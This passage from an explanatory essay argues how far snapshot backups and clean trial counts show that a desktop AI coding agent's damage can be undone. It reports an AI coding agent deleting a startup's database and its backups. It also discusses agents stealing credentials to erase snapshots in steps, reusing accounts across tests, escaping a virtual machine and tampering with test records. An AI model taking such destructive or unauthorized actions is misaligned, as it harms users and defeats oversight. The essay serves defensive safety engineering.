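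PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The company began rebuilding its records by hand, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but doesn't say which copy Railway restored from. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore the data without Railway's help, so the deletion is at best R3 (hard to recover) in Waghmare and Sufi's classification.

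Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletions of backups. That is a clear improvement, but if an agent deletes something on Friday evening, the user has only until Sunday evening to notice.

A safer design has the store's computer fetch the snapshots, so that the user's desktop never holds a password for the store. If the desktop has to send them, its credential should let it add snapshots but not read, change or delete them. Deleting a snapshot should require a login that the user keeps on another device.

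The store also shouldn't delete its oldest snapshots to make room for new ones, because an agent could then push out the good ones by creating a lot of junk. Hermes, for example, limits the number of checkpoints, so a long run of bad changes could displace the last good one. A full store should instead refuse new snapshots, which under the second condition also stops further commits.

The agent's lack of a credential for the snapshot store is better evidence that it can't delete snapshots than any number of failed attempts to delete one. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, rather than because they didn't crash during testing.

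### Keeping snapshots long enough

The right retention period depends on how long damage goes unnoticed. If the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of m days, the share of damage that someone discovers only after R days is

e^(−R/m)

If the delay averages ten days, a 48-hour snapshot window would be too short in 82 percent of cases. A 30-day window would be too short in 5 percent, and a 90-day window in about 0.01 percent.

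Real delays probably have a longer tail than this, because people open some files only once a year. The user could keep daily snapshots for 90 days and monthly ones for two years. But monthly snapshots taken on the first would miss a scan that the user adds on the 3rd and the agent deletes on the 20th, so snapshots taken before commits that delete files should also be kept for two years. These long-term copies should contain only files.

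### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials without a failure, this gives 0.99 percent, so the failure rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives limits of 13.9 percent for 20 clean trials and 5.8 percent for 50. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. If the developer fixes the fault, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

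Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how often the user relies on the protection. If a user runs 250 tasks a year and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking an email, the chance of at least one leak that year is 92 percent. For a 90 percent chance of a year without leaks, the rate per task has to be below 0.042 percent, and showing that would take about 7,100 trials without a leak.

The calculation is harder when an attack takes several steps, such as finding a credential, reaching the store, turning off its deletion delay and erasing the snapshots. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task in which an agent has failed ten out of ten tries at each step. They calculate how many more tries the agent could have while they remain 97.5 percent confident, based on this record, that its chance of completing the task is at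 most 1 percent. The answer is at least 169 tries at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed.

Rolling back the branch after each task removes any stolen password the agent has saved there, which helps make the agent start over. It doesn't remove progress stored elsewhere, such as the GitHub accounts that agents reused in AISI's test. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't establish.

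### Why repeated trials don't cover new situations

Running one script 300 times shows that the system handles that script reliably. But if the system always skips files in a nested subvolume and the script uses no such files, all 300 runs will pass. Waghmare and Sufi therefore describe their 64 Git and SQLite results as 16 kinds of scenario, since the rest were text variants and repeats.

Wang and Qi found the same problem in the errors of another AI judge, which wrongly approved four attempts, all on the same task. The upper limit on its error rate was near 20 percent when they counted attempts and near 37 percent when they counted tasks. Showing a rate of 5 percent or less would take about 59 different tasks with no errors.

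By the same reasoning, a tester who runs 30 scripts ten times each has closer to 30 trials than 300, and the upper limit is 9.5 percent. Even that limit is valid only if the scripts are a random sample of what the agent will do, but testers usually write scripts for problems they have already thought of.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) offers a partial solution. It divides the work into kinds of task, estimates the failure rate for each, and weights the rates by how often each kind appears in a log of actual use. For example, restores might fail after 0.1 percent of folder-tidying tasks and 10 percent of tasks that leave a database running. The overall rate would then be 0.3 percent for a user whose tasks are 2 percent database work and about 5 percent for one whose tasks are half database work, so the same system can be good enough for the first user but not the second.

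Test results also become outdated. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), which is about self-driving cars, warns that relying on old results after conditions change leads to overconfidence, but that discarding them all wastes useful information. Lee and colleagues add that the company behind an AI model may update it in ways the system owner can't control. On the desktop, a new model hardly affects the scripted restore tests, because the script rather than the agent does the damage, but it does affect any estimate of how often the agent will need a rollback. The restore tests must be repeated after an operating-system update or when a new cloud folder is connected.

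*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends stating how long a claim remains valid and what would invalidate it. A home user could record the date of the last drill and the software versions, and set a reminder to repeat the drill every three months and after major updates.

### What the safety case can't cover

A perfect restore does nothing about information that has already left the computer. Changing a leaked password prevents further use but doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Wang and Qi measured a milder case in customer-service agents. Restoring the agents' saved instructions brought back their earlier behaviour, but the changed instructions had altered the outcome of 17 percent of tasks, beyond normal variation, while they were in use.

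The claim also ends after 90 days. If the user opens last year's tax return in month four and finds it empty, the file may be unrecoverable even if the system worked as promised.

If the agent escaped the virtual machine, it would undermine almost every other protection. It could change the original files directly, read the user's credentials and perhaps find one for the store. Three hundred clean trials are weak evidence against this risk, because a single undiscovered flaw could make every later attempt succeed. Singh and colleagues also warn that an attacker could tamper with the test environment or its records to make a failed test look like a pass. The logs and fingerprints should therefore be kept with the snapshots, where the agent can't reach them.

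Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision already made. To avoid this, a named person has to examine the remaining risks and either accept them or pay for more protection. On a home computer, that person is usually the user. But if the scans include a client's confidential contracts, the client bears part of the risk, so the user should get the client's consent or leave those files out of the branch.
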